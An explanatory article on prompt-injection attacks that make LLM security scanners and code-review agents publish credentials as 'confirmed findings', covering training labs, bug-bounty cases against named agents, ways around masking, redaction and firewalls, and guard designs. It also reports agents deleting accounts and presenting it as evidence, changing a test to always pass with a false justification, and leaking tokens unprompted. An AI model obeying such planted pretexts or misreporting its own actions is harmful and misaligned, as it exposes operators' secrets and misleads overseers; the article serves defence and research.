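# Data leaks disguised as security findings in LLM vulnerability scanners

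## What an LLM vulnerability scanner does and how a web page can steer it

A vulnerability scanner is a program that looks for security weaknesses in software. A company runs one on its website or on a product's source code and gets back a list of findings, which are the weaknesses the scanner reports, usually with evidence that each one is real. The most convincing evidence is a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone could exploit the weakness. Scanners have existed for decades, but LLM scanners are newer. They use a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to decide what to test, send requests or run tools, and write up the findings.

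Letting a language model make those decisions also gives strangers a way to influence them, because the model relies on the text it reads, and strangers wrote some of the text on most websites.

### Fixed checks and chosen ones

Burp Scanner, from the web security company PortSwigger, is typical of the older kind of scanner. It first crawls the site, following links, submitting forms and logging in where necessary, to build a map of it. It then tests the site, a phase that PortSwigger's *Auditing* describes in detail. The scanner picks out the "insertion points" in each request, which are pieces of data the server might process, such as a form field or a cookie. It puts test inputs into them one at a time and analyses how the site responds. Some checks only examine ordinary traffic, while others send altered requests. The most intrusive of these simulate real attacks and can damage the site's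 data.

None of this depends on what a page means. To a conventional scanner, a customer's product review is a string of characters to match against known patterns, and a review full of orders has no more influence on the next test than a review of a kettle. (Links in the review are another matter, since the crawler may follow them.)

An LLM scanner relies on the meaning of what it reads. According to PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, it interprets each response, works out what state the application is in, and picks its next test and tool accordingly. A list of attack signatures can't determine whether one customer should be able to cancel another's order, because that depends on how the shop is supposed to work. A scanner that can follow the text on the page might notice the flaw.

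Both kinds of scanner log in, and the use of AI no longer clearly separates them either, because PortSwigger's Burp now has an option that uses AI to filter out false alarms in one difficult class of checks. A model that only sorts results has much less capability to misuse than one that chooses requests, so asking what a scanner's model can do tells a buyer more than asking whether it has one.

Research on the more autonomous tools has grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) covers 81 papers, of which 2 date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Early systems such as PentestGPT could only propose a command, which a person typed in before pasting the result back. Later systems have their own tools and run the whole cycle without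 help, which is faster but removes a person who might have noticed a strange command before it ran.

### One scan, from login to report

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, describe the cycle as a loop of observing, planning and acting, in which the model looks at the target's current state, decides on a step, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. They also point out that this loop is odd from a security point of view because its input comes from a system that an adversary may control and its output turns directly into commands.

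AWS Security Agent, a commercial scanner from Amazon, shows how the loop fits into a full product. Suppose a company uses it to test an online shop where customers can post reviews.

The scanner receives secrets before it opens any page. AWS's *Create a penetration test* describes a form where the operator can supply usernames and passwords for the shop, a role that grants access to the company's cloud resources, a connection to its private network, and the source code. When the scan begins, a sign-in component, which AWS describes as part language model and part fixed code, finds the login page, tries the credentials and keeps the session alive for the rest of the scan.

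The scanner next runs a baseline scan, which lists the addresses on the site that look worth attacking and analyses the source code if the operator has supplied it. It then runs a set of standard tasks, with one group for each common type of weakness. After that, the guided explorer, the most flexible part of the scanner, uses the earlier results to write a test plan for this shop and revises the plan as the shop responds. Worker agents carry out the tasks with tools that include code executors and fuzzers (programs that feed large numbers of unexpected inputs to a page).

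Text written by outsiders can enter the model's input throughout this exploration. If a worker opens a product page, for example, the model reads the reviews on it. More secrets can enter the same way, because a scanner with a privileged login may open an administrator's settings page or an internal service to test it. AWS says customers cannot preview the plan, because it depends on what the exploration finds, but they can follow the logs in real time and stop a run that is going wrong. Most runs finish within 16 hours, so monitoring one from start to finish could take many hours.

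Language models produce plausible but false findings, so before reporting a candidate finding, AWS tests it with fixed validation programs and with other model-based agents that try to exploit it. The final report includes the evidence of exploitation. Requiring this proof is sensible, but an attacker can imitate it to make a data leak look like a finding.

The report is only one of the scanner's outputs. Every request it sends to the shop is another, including a request that submits a review. The logs record the requests made and the responses received. If the operator has switched on automatic repairs, the scanner may also open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the source code. AWS warns that everyone with read access to the repository may be able to see them.

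### Why page text can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is the placing of text in content that a model will read, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced the idea for applications built on language models in general. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV that instructs the model to approve the CV. The attack is indirect because the candidate reaches the model through the CV, without access to the recruiter's system.

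With a scanner, the attacker leaves the text in a comment, blog post or review. The scanner reads it during the crawl, the model treats it as a step in its plan, and a tool carries out the step. According to PortSwigger, possible results include deleted users, changed account settings, requests to internal services unreachable from the public internet, and disclosure of private data.

Developers try to make the model obey its operator and treat everything on a web page as material to examine. This is hard to guarantee because the operator's instructions, the page, earlier results and the model's own working notes all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, describes everything as getting "glued together".

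Developers wrap each stretch of text in the sequence in tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. A page that the scanner fetches is tagged as tool text, which is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but should not obey it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine which source a model attributes text to. They trained small classifiers to identify, from the model's internal activity, the source it was attributing each token to. During training the text stayed the same and only the tags changed, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged an entire conversation about gardening as user text. For passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifiers still assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and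 2% to user text, which shows that the wording had influenced the model more than the tags had.

This seems to matter in practice. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send data out, and the share that succeeded rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Models often ignore injected orders, but nobody has been able to make them do so every time.

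Older software does have such boundaries. In SQL injection, an attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the data separately, so that it can never run the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far, with no underlying distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to favour its operator's instructions and marking off outside content both lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove the problem the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

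### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this kind of problem a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the records.

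Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and whoever was running it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

A logged-in LLM scanner is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, but its problem is worse. Tymshare's user was entitled to give the compiler a file name, whereas the author of a product review isn't entitled to give the scanner anything, and the scanner's model has to infer this from the text alone. Hardy could repair the compiler by replacing file names with capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. A user could then pass along only the permissions that the user held. David C calls language models "inherently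 confusable" and sees no such repair for the model itself. The remaining option is to give the scanner less authority to misuse, a principle known as least privilege.

PortSwigger compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a person who is logged in to a site such as a bank visits a malicious page in the same browser. The page makes the browser send the bank a request, and the browser automatically attaches the person's login cookie, so the request looks genuine. The attacker could not make that request directly, so they get a more privileged party to make it. In the scanner attack, the scanner corresponds to the browser and a planted review to the malicious page.

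An LLM scanner can leak data that a forged browser request normally cannot. When an attacker's page makes a victim's browser send a forged request to a bank, the bank's response goes back to the browser, and the page normally cannot read it. An LLM scanner reads the responses to its requests to look for vulnerabilities, and it can then write what it has read somewhere else.

### Three conditions for stealing data

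Willison identifies three capabilities that together expose a system to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of them prevents this form of theft.

A scanner with a login commonly has all three. The operator deliberately gave it access to private data, since the parts of a site behind the login are often the most worth testing. It encounters untrusted content on any site that publishes what its users write. It can also send data out, because making web requests is most of what a web scanner does. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can carry stolen information, even if the request only loads an image.

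Restricting those requests prevents only some leaks. AWS blocks, at the network level, any request to an address outside the targets and supporting sites that the operator has listed, so the scanner can't send data directly to an attacker's own server. But the shop under test is on the list, and a review posted there is public. In the data theft that PortSwigger describes, the scanner retrieves something sensitive during normal testing, a planted review contains instructions for the model to disclose it, and the scanner posts it in a form or feedback field that the attacker can see.

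Some scans don't meet all three conditions. A scanner that has no login and tests a site with no private pages or user content gives an attacker little to steal and reads little that could mislead it. AWS recommends testing on a pre-production copy of a site, and if outsiders cannot reach that copy, they cannot plant comments there. The protection is weaker when the company fills the copy with real data, because that brings over customer records and any planted reviews. More people may also be able to read the scanner's logs and reports than can reach the copy.

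### Code-review agents in build pipelines

In several of the reported attacks, the agent reviews source code instead of a website. It runs inside a build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish software whenever its code changes.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has a built-in pipeline system called GitHub Actions, which Microsoft (2026) describes. A workflow is a file that lists jobs to run when something happens in the repository, such as a new pull request or comment. GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Depending on the configuration, the runner may hold a token for the repository, cloud credentials, keys for outside services, and tokens for publishing packages. Publishing tokens are especially attractive to attackers because whoever holds one may be able to ship a tampered version of the software to everyone who uses it.

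Developers have put language models into this environment. The tool described in Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* runs automatically on each new pull request, checks the changes for vulnerabilities and comments beside the relevant lines. AWS Security Agent can also post its findings as comments on a pull request. These agents are LLM scanners that read code instead of web pages. Besides the code, they read the pull request's title, description and discussion, which almost anyone can write on a public project.

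How much such an agent can leak depends partly on the event that starts the workflow. When a pull request comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the project), the ordinary trigger gives the job read-only permissions and no secrets, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*. Workflows started by comments or issues don't have the same restriction. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes another trigger, which gives the job the main repository's token and access to repository and organisation secrets, even for pull requests from forks. GitHub advises using the ordinary trigger for jobs that don't need secrets. But an AI reviewer that calls an outside model usually needs a key for that model, so a maintainer who wants strangers' contributions reviewed automatically has a reason to choose the riskier trigger.

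Microsoft's advice for these workflows, the "Agents Rule of Two", is close to Willison's three conditions. A workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The last item is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that damages a project without sending anything out. A review agent that holds credentials while it reads strangers' pull requests and comments on them breaks the rule in normal operation. On a public repository, anyone can read the comments, and often the build log too, so secrets can leak through either. SecurityWeek has reported on researchers who got a security-review agent to extract credentials and reveal them in a log entry or in a comment as a security finding.

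## Recognising a leak that is presented as a finding

An attacker can get a review agent to post a credential as a security finding without diverting it from its job. The attacker only has to plant text describing a weakness that the agent could confirm by publishing the credential. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, calls this a task-aligned injection. The text looks like a helpful suggestion, a system notice or a refinement of the task, so acting on it appears to serve the user's goal. PortSwigger's training material covers a version of this for scanners and says that an instruction is more credible if it looks like a security finding that needs verification.

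### Four conditions for the leak

A leak of this kind needs all of the following:

1. The scanner can read a secret.
2. The scanner can write to an attacker-readable destination, which is any place that it can write to and the attacker can read, such as a public comment or a build log.
3. The scanner's job includes confirming weaknesses as well as suspecting them.
4. Some text that the scanner reads describes a weakness whose "proof" is the publication of the secret.

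Willison's three conditions for data theft cover most of this list. The remaining item is the scanner's duty to confirm findings, which gives it a seemingly legitimate reason to do what the attacker wants.

A scanner with no access to secrets can publish only worthless data if it acts on the false claim. But the operator has to consider everything the scanner could fetch, not only the credentials supplied at the start, because a planted comment can send a logged-in scanner to a settings page it hasn't opened yet.

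If the scanner's output isn't posted where outsiders can read it, the secret stays in the scanner's own records. It can still leak later if a colleague pastes the report into a public issue, or if a private repository becomes public with its old comments.

The requirement to confirm findings is harder to give up, because it is a selling point. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a code-scanning agent that tries to trigger each potential vulnerability to confirm that it is exploitable, and OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation lists fewer false alarms as a benefit of validation. If a scanner only listed its suspicions, a planted claim would be one more item for a person to judge. But that person would also have to sort through more false alarms, and the attacker could try another pretext, such as a request that seems to come from the account's owner. Both OpenAI tools keep the confirmation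 step but run it in an isolated environment, so a secret that the scanner "publishes" there reaches no one. A scanner testing a live website often can't do this, because its target is the public site.

If the site contains no text from outsiders, an attacker cannot supply the claim, but the scanner can still leak data by accident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an incident where a coding agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to an overeager model, with no attacker involved.

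A scanner can leak a secret only if it has access to the secret and somewhere to send it. The duty to confirm findings and the planted claim only provide a pretext. An operator who removes the secret or the destination is therefore also protected against other pretexts, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### PortSwigger's training labs

In 2026 PortSwigger created a series of exercises in which security testers attack AI scanners. The trainee has an ordinary account on a practice website, and the site's scanner has the login details of another user, Carlos, so it can explore pages behind the login. In the *Lab* on destructive actions, the trainee has to get the scanner to delete Carlos's account.

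In PortSwigger's *Lab* on exfiltration, the trainee tries to obtain the API key of a user named Carlos, a string that lets a program act on his behalf. The trainee leaves a comment on a blog post and starts a scan. If the attack works, the scanner looks up the key and posts it as a new comment, where any visitor can read it, including the trainee. PortSwigger's published solution presents the disclosure as verification of a weakness.

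In PortSwigger's *Lab* on secondary vulnerabilities, the trainee gets the scanner to send a request that the site's own routing delivers to a system on the internal network, which is closed to outsiders. In another lab, the trainee again steals the key, this time from a scanner with defences.

The scanners run on a live language model, and PortSwigger warns trainees that they may have to rephrase their text or repeat the scan. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail.

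In June 2026 a practitioner published an account of working through all four labs. In the last lab, a classifier attached warnings to suspicious comments before the scanner read them, and the scanner masked secrets in its own output. According to this account, the scanner at first reported that the key was exposed but masked its value. When the planted text presented disclosure as the way to verify a weakness, the scanner posted the whole key in a public comment and labelled the result a confirmed vulnerability.

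This is one person's account of a training exercise, with no success rate or controlled comparison, and the model is so unpredictable that some of the difference may have been luck. Vivekanandan's *PortSwigger Lab Writeup* reports the same outcome on the same lab, but only after several scans. During those scans, the scanner also created and tested its own attack script on the site without being asked. Both accounts use the same pretext as PortSwigger's published solution to the earlier lab, so they are weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

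The scanner masked the key under one description of the task and published it under another, so the masking seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the situation. A fixed filter that recognised the key would have blocked it both times.

### Why checking the claim doesn't help

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to want a more sceptical model. In the study, eight models judged the same code while only the surrounding information varied, such as the author's seniority, the wording of the task or the verdict of an earlier analysis. All eight changed some of their verdicts. On the study's measure of susceptibility, the earlier verdict scored 23.5% on average and the wording of the task 33.2%. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. A comment that announces a weakness is much like an earlier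 verdict, though it comes from a stranger.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that models treat alarms more carefully than this suggests. The study ran 16,572 audits of C and C++ functions with eleven model configurations, supplying notes from a code analyser that were sometimes falsified. A false assurance that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false alarm that a check was missing never lowered accuracy significantly and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

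A planted claim that a website fails to hide secrets is an alarm, so based on Liu and Gao's results, a model would probably investigate it before accepting it. Their models investigated by rereading code, which is harmless, but a scanner would test this claim by putting a secret into a public comment to see whether the site hides it, and that exposes the secret. A scanner that tests every claim would therefore leak more reliably than one that records claims without testing them. This goes beyond what Liu and Gao tested, since their models only judged code and could not publish anything. They recommend verifying a tool's claims in a separate step, which for a scanner would need its own limits on what it may send.

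The claim may even be true, since most comment forms publish whatever a user types, including a key. Because the test is almost certain to succeed, it reveals little about whether the form is vulnerable, but an attacker can use it to steal a key.

It would also not be enough to stop models from mistaking page text for instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes that mistake from "judgment manipulation", in which the agent correctly identifies the text as outside data but the data still influence its decision. A scanner could correctly classify a comment as a stranger's unverified allegation, follow none of the instructions in it, and still choose to test the allegation.

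### A guard that ignores the reason

Suppose that a guard, either an ordinary program or a second model, has to allow or block everything the scanner sends. One design considers the data, the destination and the scanner's stated reason together:

allow or block = g(data, destination, reason)

The scanner forms its reason after reading the site, so the attacker's text can influence that reason. If the guard would block a key from going to a page for one reason but allow the same key to go to the same page for another, the attacker only has to get the scanner to give the second reason. For example, the guard might block the key when the reason is "Someone in the comments wants the key" but allow it when the reason is "I am confirming a vulnerability". The practitioner's account of the defended lab fits this pattern, with the model acting as its own guard.

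The alternative leaves the reason out:

allow or block = f(data, destination)

Once the data and the destination are fixed, the reason given for sending the data doesn't change whether it is a leak. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's systems limit the size of the refund.

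*ALIBI* (2026) gives good evidence that planted text can end up in a model's stated reasons. It describes an attack that hides vulnerabilities from four LLM-based detectors by adding false reassurances to code comments. In one example, the comment claims that Frama-C, a program that analyses C code, has verified the dangerous operations. The detector doesn't check this against the code, and cites the invented verification as its reason for calling the code safe. A guard that read this reason would be reading the attacker's claim, repeated by the detector.

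Leaving out the reason isn't enough. The attacker can still influence which data the scanner picks up and where it tries to send them, so the guard has to decide correctly for every combination of data and destination. It also has to identify both without relying on the scanner's description of them. If the guard accepts the scanner's claim that a key is an expired test key, it is again letting the scanner's reason affect its decision. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads them, keeping the mark across sessions, and blocking any tool call that would carry marked data to an unauthorised destination.

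The idea is much older than language-model agents. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic studied programs that release some secret information on purpose. In one example, the program copies a secret into a public place if a certain variable is true. An attacker who can change that variable controls whether the release happens, and one who can substitute a different secret controls what is released. They call the release robust if attackers can do neither, so that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who merely watches. In the scanner's case, the planted claim works like the variable because it determines whether the release happens.

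They admit that this requirement is too strict for many useful systems. Their relaxed version adds an explicit endorsement step that marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted. A security engineer who reads the claim and approves the test would be doing something similar, and might be fooled too.

Agent designers have begun to separate decisions from reasons in this way. *Trident* (2026) uses one model to make the plan, another to read the untrusted data and a third to write the security policy, while a conventional program checks every output. *Trident* withholds the planner's requests from the policy model because untrusted text may have shaped them.

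Anthropic's coding agent has a guard model that judges its riskier actions. The guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic says it removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the guard to a bad decision. In its example, a file contains an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address for validation. The guard doesn't need to see the file, because sending out secrets contradicts the user's request regardless of what prompted the agent to do it.

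This guard considers the user's messages as well as the data and its destination. An attacker who can't write those messages can't use them to influence the decision, but the guard can still misinterpret them. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic collected from real sessions with overeager agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. This is a problem for scanners because their operators routinely give them broad permission to confirm findings, and a guard could treat that as permission to publish a key.

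A guard that ignores the reasons given for an action will sometimes block a legitimate demonstration. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that AI agents can't escape this trade-off, since rules strict enough to stop every false justification will also stop some true ones. This is probably a minor problem for a scanner, because a legitimate test rarely needs to put a real secret in a public place.

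### Questions for the reviewer

Vulnerability disclosure policies already set limits for human testers. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other federal agencies, tells researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as necessary to confirm it and never to use an exploit to exfiltrate data. Once they have confirmed the weakness or come across sensitive data, they must stop, notify the affected agency and disclose the data to nobody else. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* adds that people should test only on their own accounts or ones they have explicit permission to use. These rules were written for outside researchers, not for scanners working for a site's operator, but they are a reasonable standard for a scanner's demonstrations too.

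Someone reviewing a scanner's proof of concept can turn them into four questions. Who asked for this proof? Whose data does it use? Who can read the place where the data went? Does the claim need the real value? (They overlap with the five features that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use to judge a flow of information: its sender, receiver, subject, type and authority.)

In a hypothetical example, a kettle shop's scanner has a support employee's login. During its crawl, the scanner opens a support page that displays the key the shop uses to book deliveries, so the key enters the model's input. The scanner later reads the reviews of a kettle. One review, from an account created the day before, doesn't mention kettles. It claims that the shop fails to hide keys in reviews and proposes a way to check.

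The model adds the check to its plan, and the scanner submits a review with the delivery key in the text field. The shop stores the review and displays it on the product page, where the author of the earlier review, or anyone else, can copy the key. The scanner reloads the page, finds the key and records a confirmed weakness.

The same scan also finds a real flaw. A customer can see someone else's order by changing the number in an order page's URL. The operator has created two test customers with invented names and addresses. The scanner logs in as one of them, opens the other's order and saves the result in its private report.

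| Question | Key posted in a review | Order page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for the proof? | The author of a review | The operator's test plan |
| Whose data does it use? | The shop's, including a working key | An invented customer's |
| Who can read the destination? | Every visitor | The security team |
| Does the claim need the real value? | No, a made-up key would do | No, and the scanner used an invented order |

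The first question needs some judgement, because scanners are right to follow leads they find on pages. An error message that reveals an old software version is a good reason to test for that version's known flaws. A page that specifies what the proof should be is much more suspicious, especially if the proof involves a credential.

The answer to the second question can be falsely reassuring. The shop owns the delivery key and authorised the scan, but permission to test a site doesn't include permission to publish its keys. When identifying the destination, the reviewer should include indirect readers, such as everyone who can open a build log or who receives an automatic email when a new review appears.

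The last question is usually enough to tell a leak from a finding. The scanner can test whether the shop hides keys in reviews by posting a made-up string in the same format. If the shop's filter recognises only real keys, the operator can issue one that gives access to nothing and use it as a canary, a value whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak.

Checking some claims does require the real value. To find out whether an old delivery key still works, someone has to present it to the delivery company that issued it. The key doesn't need to go anywhere else, and a private record of the company's answer is enough evidence. If a live secret has gone anywhere outsiders can read it, the reviewer should treat that as a leak, whatever the answers to the other questions.

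### Why the report looks like a success

The kettle shop's report might contain a title, a severity rating, a list of steps and a screenshot of the key on the product page, and every statement in it might be true. A reviewer who repeated the steps would get the same result and publish the key a second time. An automatic validator that reruns each exploit before the scanner reports it might do the same.

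Stephen Sims, writing for the security training organisation SANS, warns that an AI-generated report can be polished and include a plausible proof of concept without proving that the bug exists. In a disguised leak, the proof is real but shows less than the report suggests. In the review form example, it shows only that a scanner with a support employee's login could publish the key. An outsider without that login had no key to post and could not get one through the form. It therefore helps to ask what an attacker could have done if the scanner had never run. Any customer could still have read other customers' orders through the order page, but an attacker could have done nothing with the review form.

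The report can also leave out the scanner's own part in the event. In the practitioner's account of the first PortSwigger lab, the scanner deleted the account and then reported the deletion as evidence of a flaw in the website. Attackers in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study based on a public competition, had to cause a similar omission deliberately, because an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then replied without revealing anything suspicious. In one case the agent changed a software test so that it always passed, and offered a false justification.

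The record of requests is therefore better evidence than the scanner's summary. In the kettle shop's log, the scanner reads a support page that displays a key and later sends the same key in a request to a public form. A reader can spot this sequence without knowing what the review said or why the model acted on it. Anyone who finds it should have the key revoked before investigating further, because deleting the review won't remove copies already made, and the report and its screenshot also contain the key.

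## Reported attacks on security agents in use

PortSwigger built its labs for trainees to attack. Since August 2025, researchers have got comparable results from agents that companies use, though mostly using the researchers' own test environments and keys. Some of these agents look for vulnerabilities, and others are general coding agents that people also use for security reviews. None of the published cases matches the kettle shop example exactly, but each part of it appears in at least one.

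### Credentials in a code review

The case that looks most like a leak presented as a finding involves Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests on GitHub. *Comment and Control* (Guan, Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes how Aonan Guan, a security engineer, attacked the tool using only the title of a pull request.

The tool copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt without checking it. It did not limit which tools the agent could use, and it gave the agent all of the job's environment variables, which are settings, often including keys, that a program receives when it starts. Guan wrote a title that appeared to end the task description and then listed commands for the agent to run. The agent ran them and included the results in its review, which the tool posted as a comment.

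Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan's first version of the attack only made the agent look up which account it was running under and return the answer as a "security finding". Guan submitted it in October 2025 to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic asked whether the same method could steal anything more sensitive, and Guan responded by getting the agent to publish an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token.

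The credentials appeared in the comment and in the build log, which few people read. Lyons adds that an attacker could then change the title to something harmless, close the pull request and delete the comment.

The comment would have looked like a security reviewer's finding to anyone glancing at the pull request. But Guan's attack relied less on a pretext than PortSwigger's labs did. He ordered the agent to run commands and call the output a finding, and the published accounts don't suggest that he gave it a false weakness to confirm. The case therefore shows that a real review tool can publish working credentials as a security finding, but it doesn't show that an attacker has to deceive the model about the reason for doing so. Because the order was explicit, an injection detector could also have looked for it.

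Anthropic rated the weakness 9.3, and later 9.4, out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale where 9 and above is critical. It paid Guan $100 and blocked the program he had used to read the keys. Guan and colleagues point out that the agent could get the same information another way, and recommend allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs instead of banning dangerous ones one by one. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still works in principle, but that he had not tried to fully bypass the fix.

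Anthropic responded mainly by warning that it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection. The tool's documentation, *claude code security review*, still carried this warning in July 2026. Anthropic advises using the tool only on trusted pull requests and having a maintainer approve outsiders' contributions before any workflow runs. On its help page, *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, however, Anthropic says the tool reviews every new pull request automatically and suggests setting it up for all repositories with production code. Someone who read only the help page could easily end up running the tool on outsiders' pull requests.

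The attack works only on repositories that override GitHub's defaults and give secrets to workflows started by outsiders' pull requests. Guan and colleagues say such repositories exist.

### The same route through other agents

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the method on two agents that aren't dedicated security tools. Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to GitHub issues, which are reports and requests that users post on a project's page. The researchers added a forged section of "trusted" content to an issue, and this section gave the agent permission to share keys. The agent posted its own API key as a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools.

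GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues, had more protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for credentials before publishing them, and used a firewall to limit where the agent could connect. Guan and colleagues got past all three. The agent's commands could still read the secrets from other processes on the machine. The scan looked for tokens in their usual format, so it missed the ones the agent had encoded. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, and the agent published the data there in a file attached to a pull request. A scanner that may contact only the shop could similarly leak data by posting a review.

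For this attack, the researchers hid their instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer would see only a harmless debugging request and assign it to Copilot. The file Copilot returned contained four credentials. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan supplied evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had meant to prevent such leaks, and paid $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

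Rein Daelman of the security company Aikido had already found this route in Google's Gemini CLI repository, where an agent sorted incoming issues. *PromptPwnd* describes an issue that got the agent to write its access tokens into the issue's public text. Daelman tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report. Aikido also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. This appears to mean that they had vulnerable workflows, since Aikido doesn't report any thefts from them.

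### A key requested for a compliance review

Microsoft came closer to giving the model a professional reason to leak data. Its researchers studied the Claude Code GitHub Action, a general agent that can review pull requests, answer comments and edit files. Anthropic had anticipated attacks, so when outsiders could trigger the agent, it ran its commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with the secrets removed. But the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could open a system file containing the job's environment variables.

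In a laboratory set-up, the researchers planted text that described the task as a compliance review. They expected the model to read the file but refuse to print a key it recognised, so the text also had the model alter the key slightly. The alteration also got the key past GitHub's automatic redaction, which looks for known formats. The agent could then have sent the key to an outside server, posted it in a comment or printed it in the build log, depending on how a project had configured its workflow.

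Microsoft says the compliance story and the altered key together overcame the model's refusal. It doesn't report trying either one alone, so the test doesn't show how much the story contributed. A compliance review is also a vaguer pretext than a vulnerability that needs proof, though both make disclosure look like part of a security job.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128, by stopping the file tool from opening several sensitive system files. This fix and the repair to Claude Code Security Review each block one way of reading a key, but, as described, both leave the key in the job.

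Other researchers reported more gaps in the same product. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese security firm, found that one of the action's modes didn't check whether a human account had triggered it, so outsiders could start workflows that should have ignored them. The firm's example was Anthropic's own workflow for sorting issues. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, the researcher RyotaK reported around fifty ways to bypass the agent's controls on permissions and commands.

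At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers from Novee presented attacks on agents running with default settings in their vendors' own repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single GitHub issue was enough to steal credentials through Anthropic's Claude Code. The attack on Google's Gemini CLI also stole credentials, and could have let an attacker tamper with software that Google distributes. With OpenAI's Codex, an attacker could leave instructions in a file that later stages of the workflow would read. Novee attributes these flaws to the software around the models, which manages their tools and permissions.

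The vendors have become somewhat more open about such flaws. When Guan and colleagues published in April, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Guan told Lyons that some users were certainly still on vulnerable versions and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* notes that a company's vulnerability scanners won't flag an outdated agent if the flaw has no CVE. Anthropic did assign a CVE to the flaw that Novee found. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which material the agent trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow and documented the file as untrusted.

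### A server that attacks its tester

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied CAI, a framework for security agents that scan a target, run commands and exploit the weaknesses they find. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and Rynning had reported the original flaw.

Researchers tested attacks in which a tester pointed an agent at a web server that an attacker controlled. The server returned a page that described a vulnerability and included a way to exploit it. In one test, the agent reported finding a vulnerability, decoded a command hidden in the page and prepared to run it. The researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command because doing so would have given the attacker control of the tester's machine.

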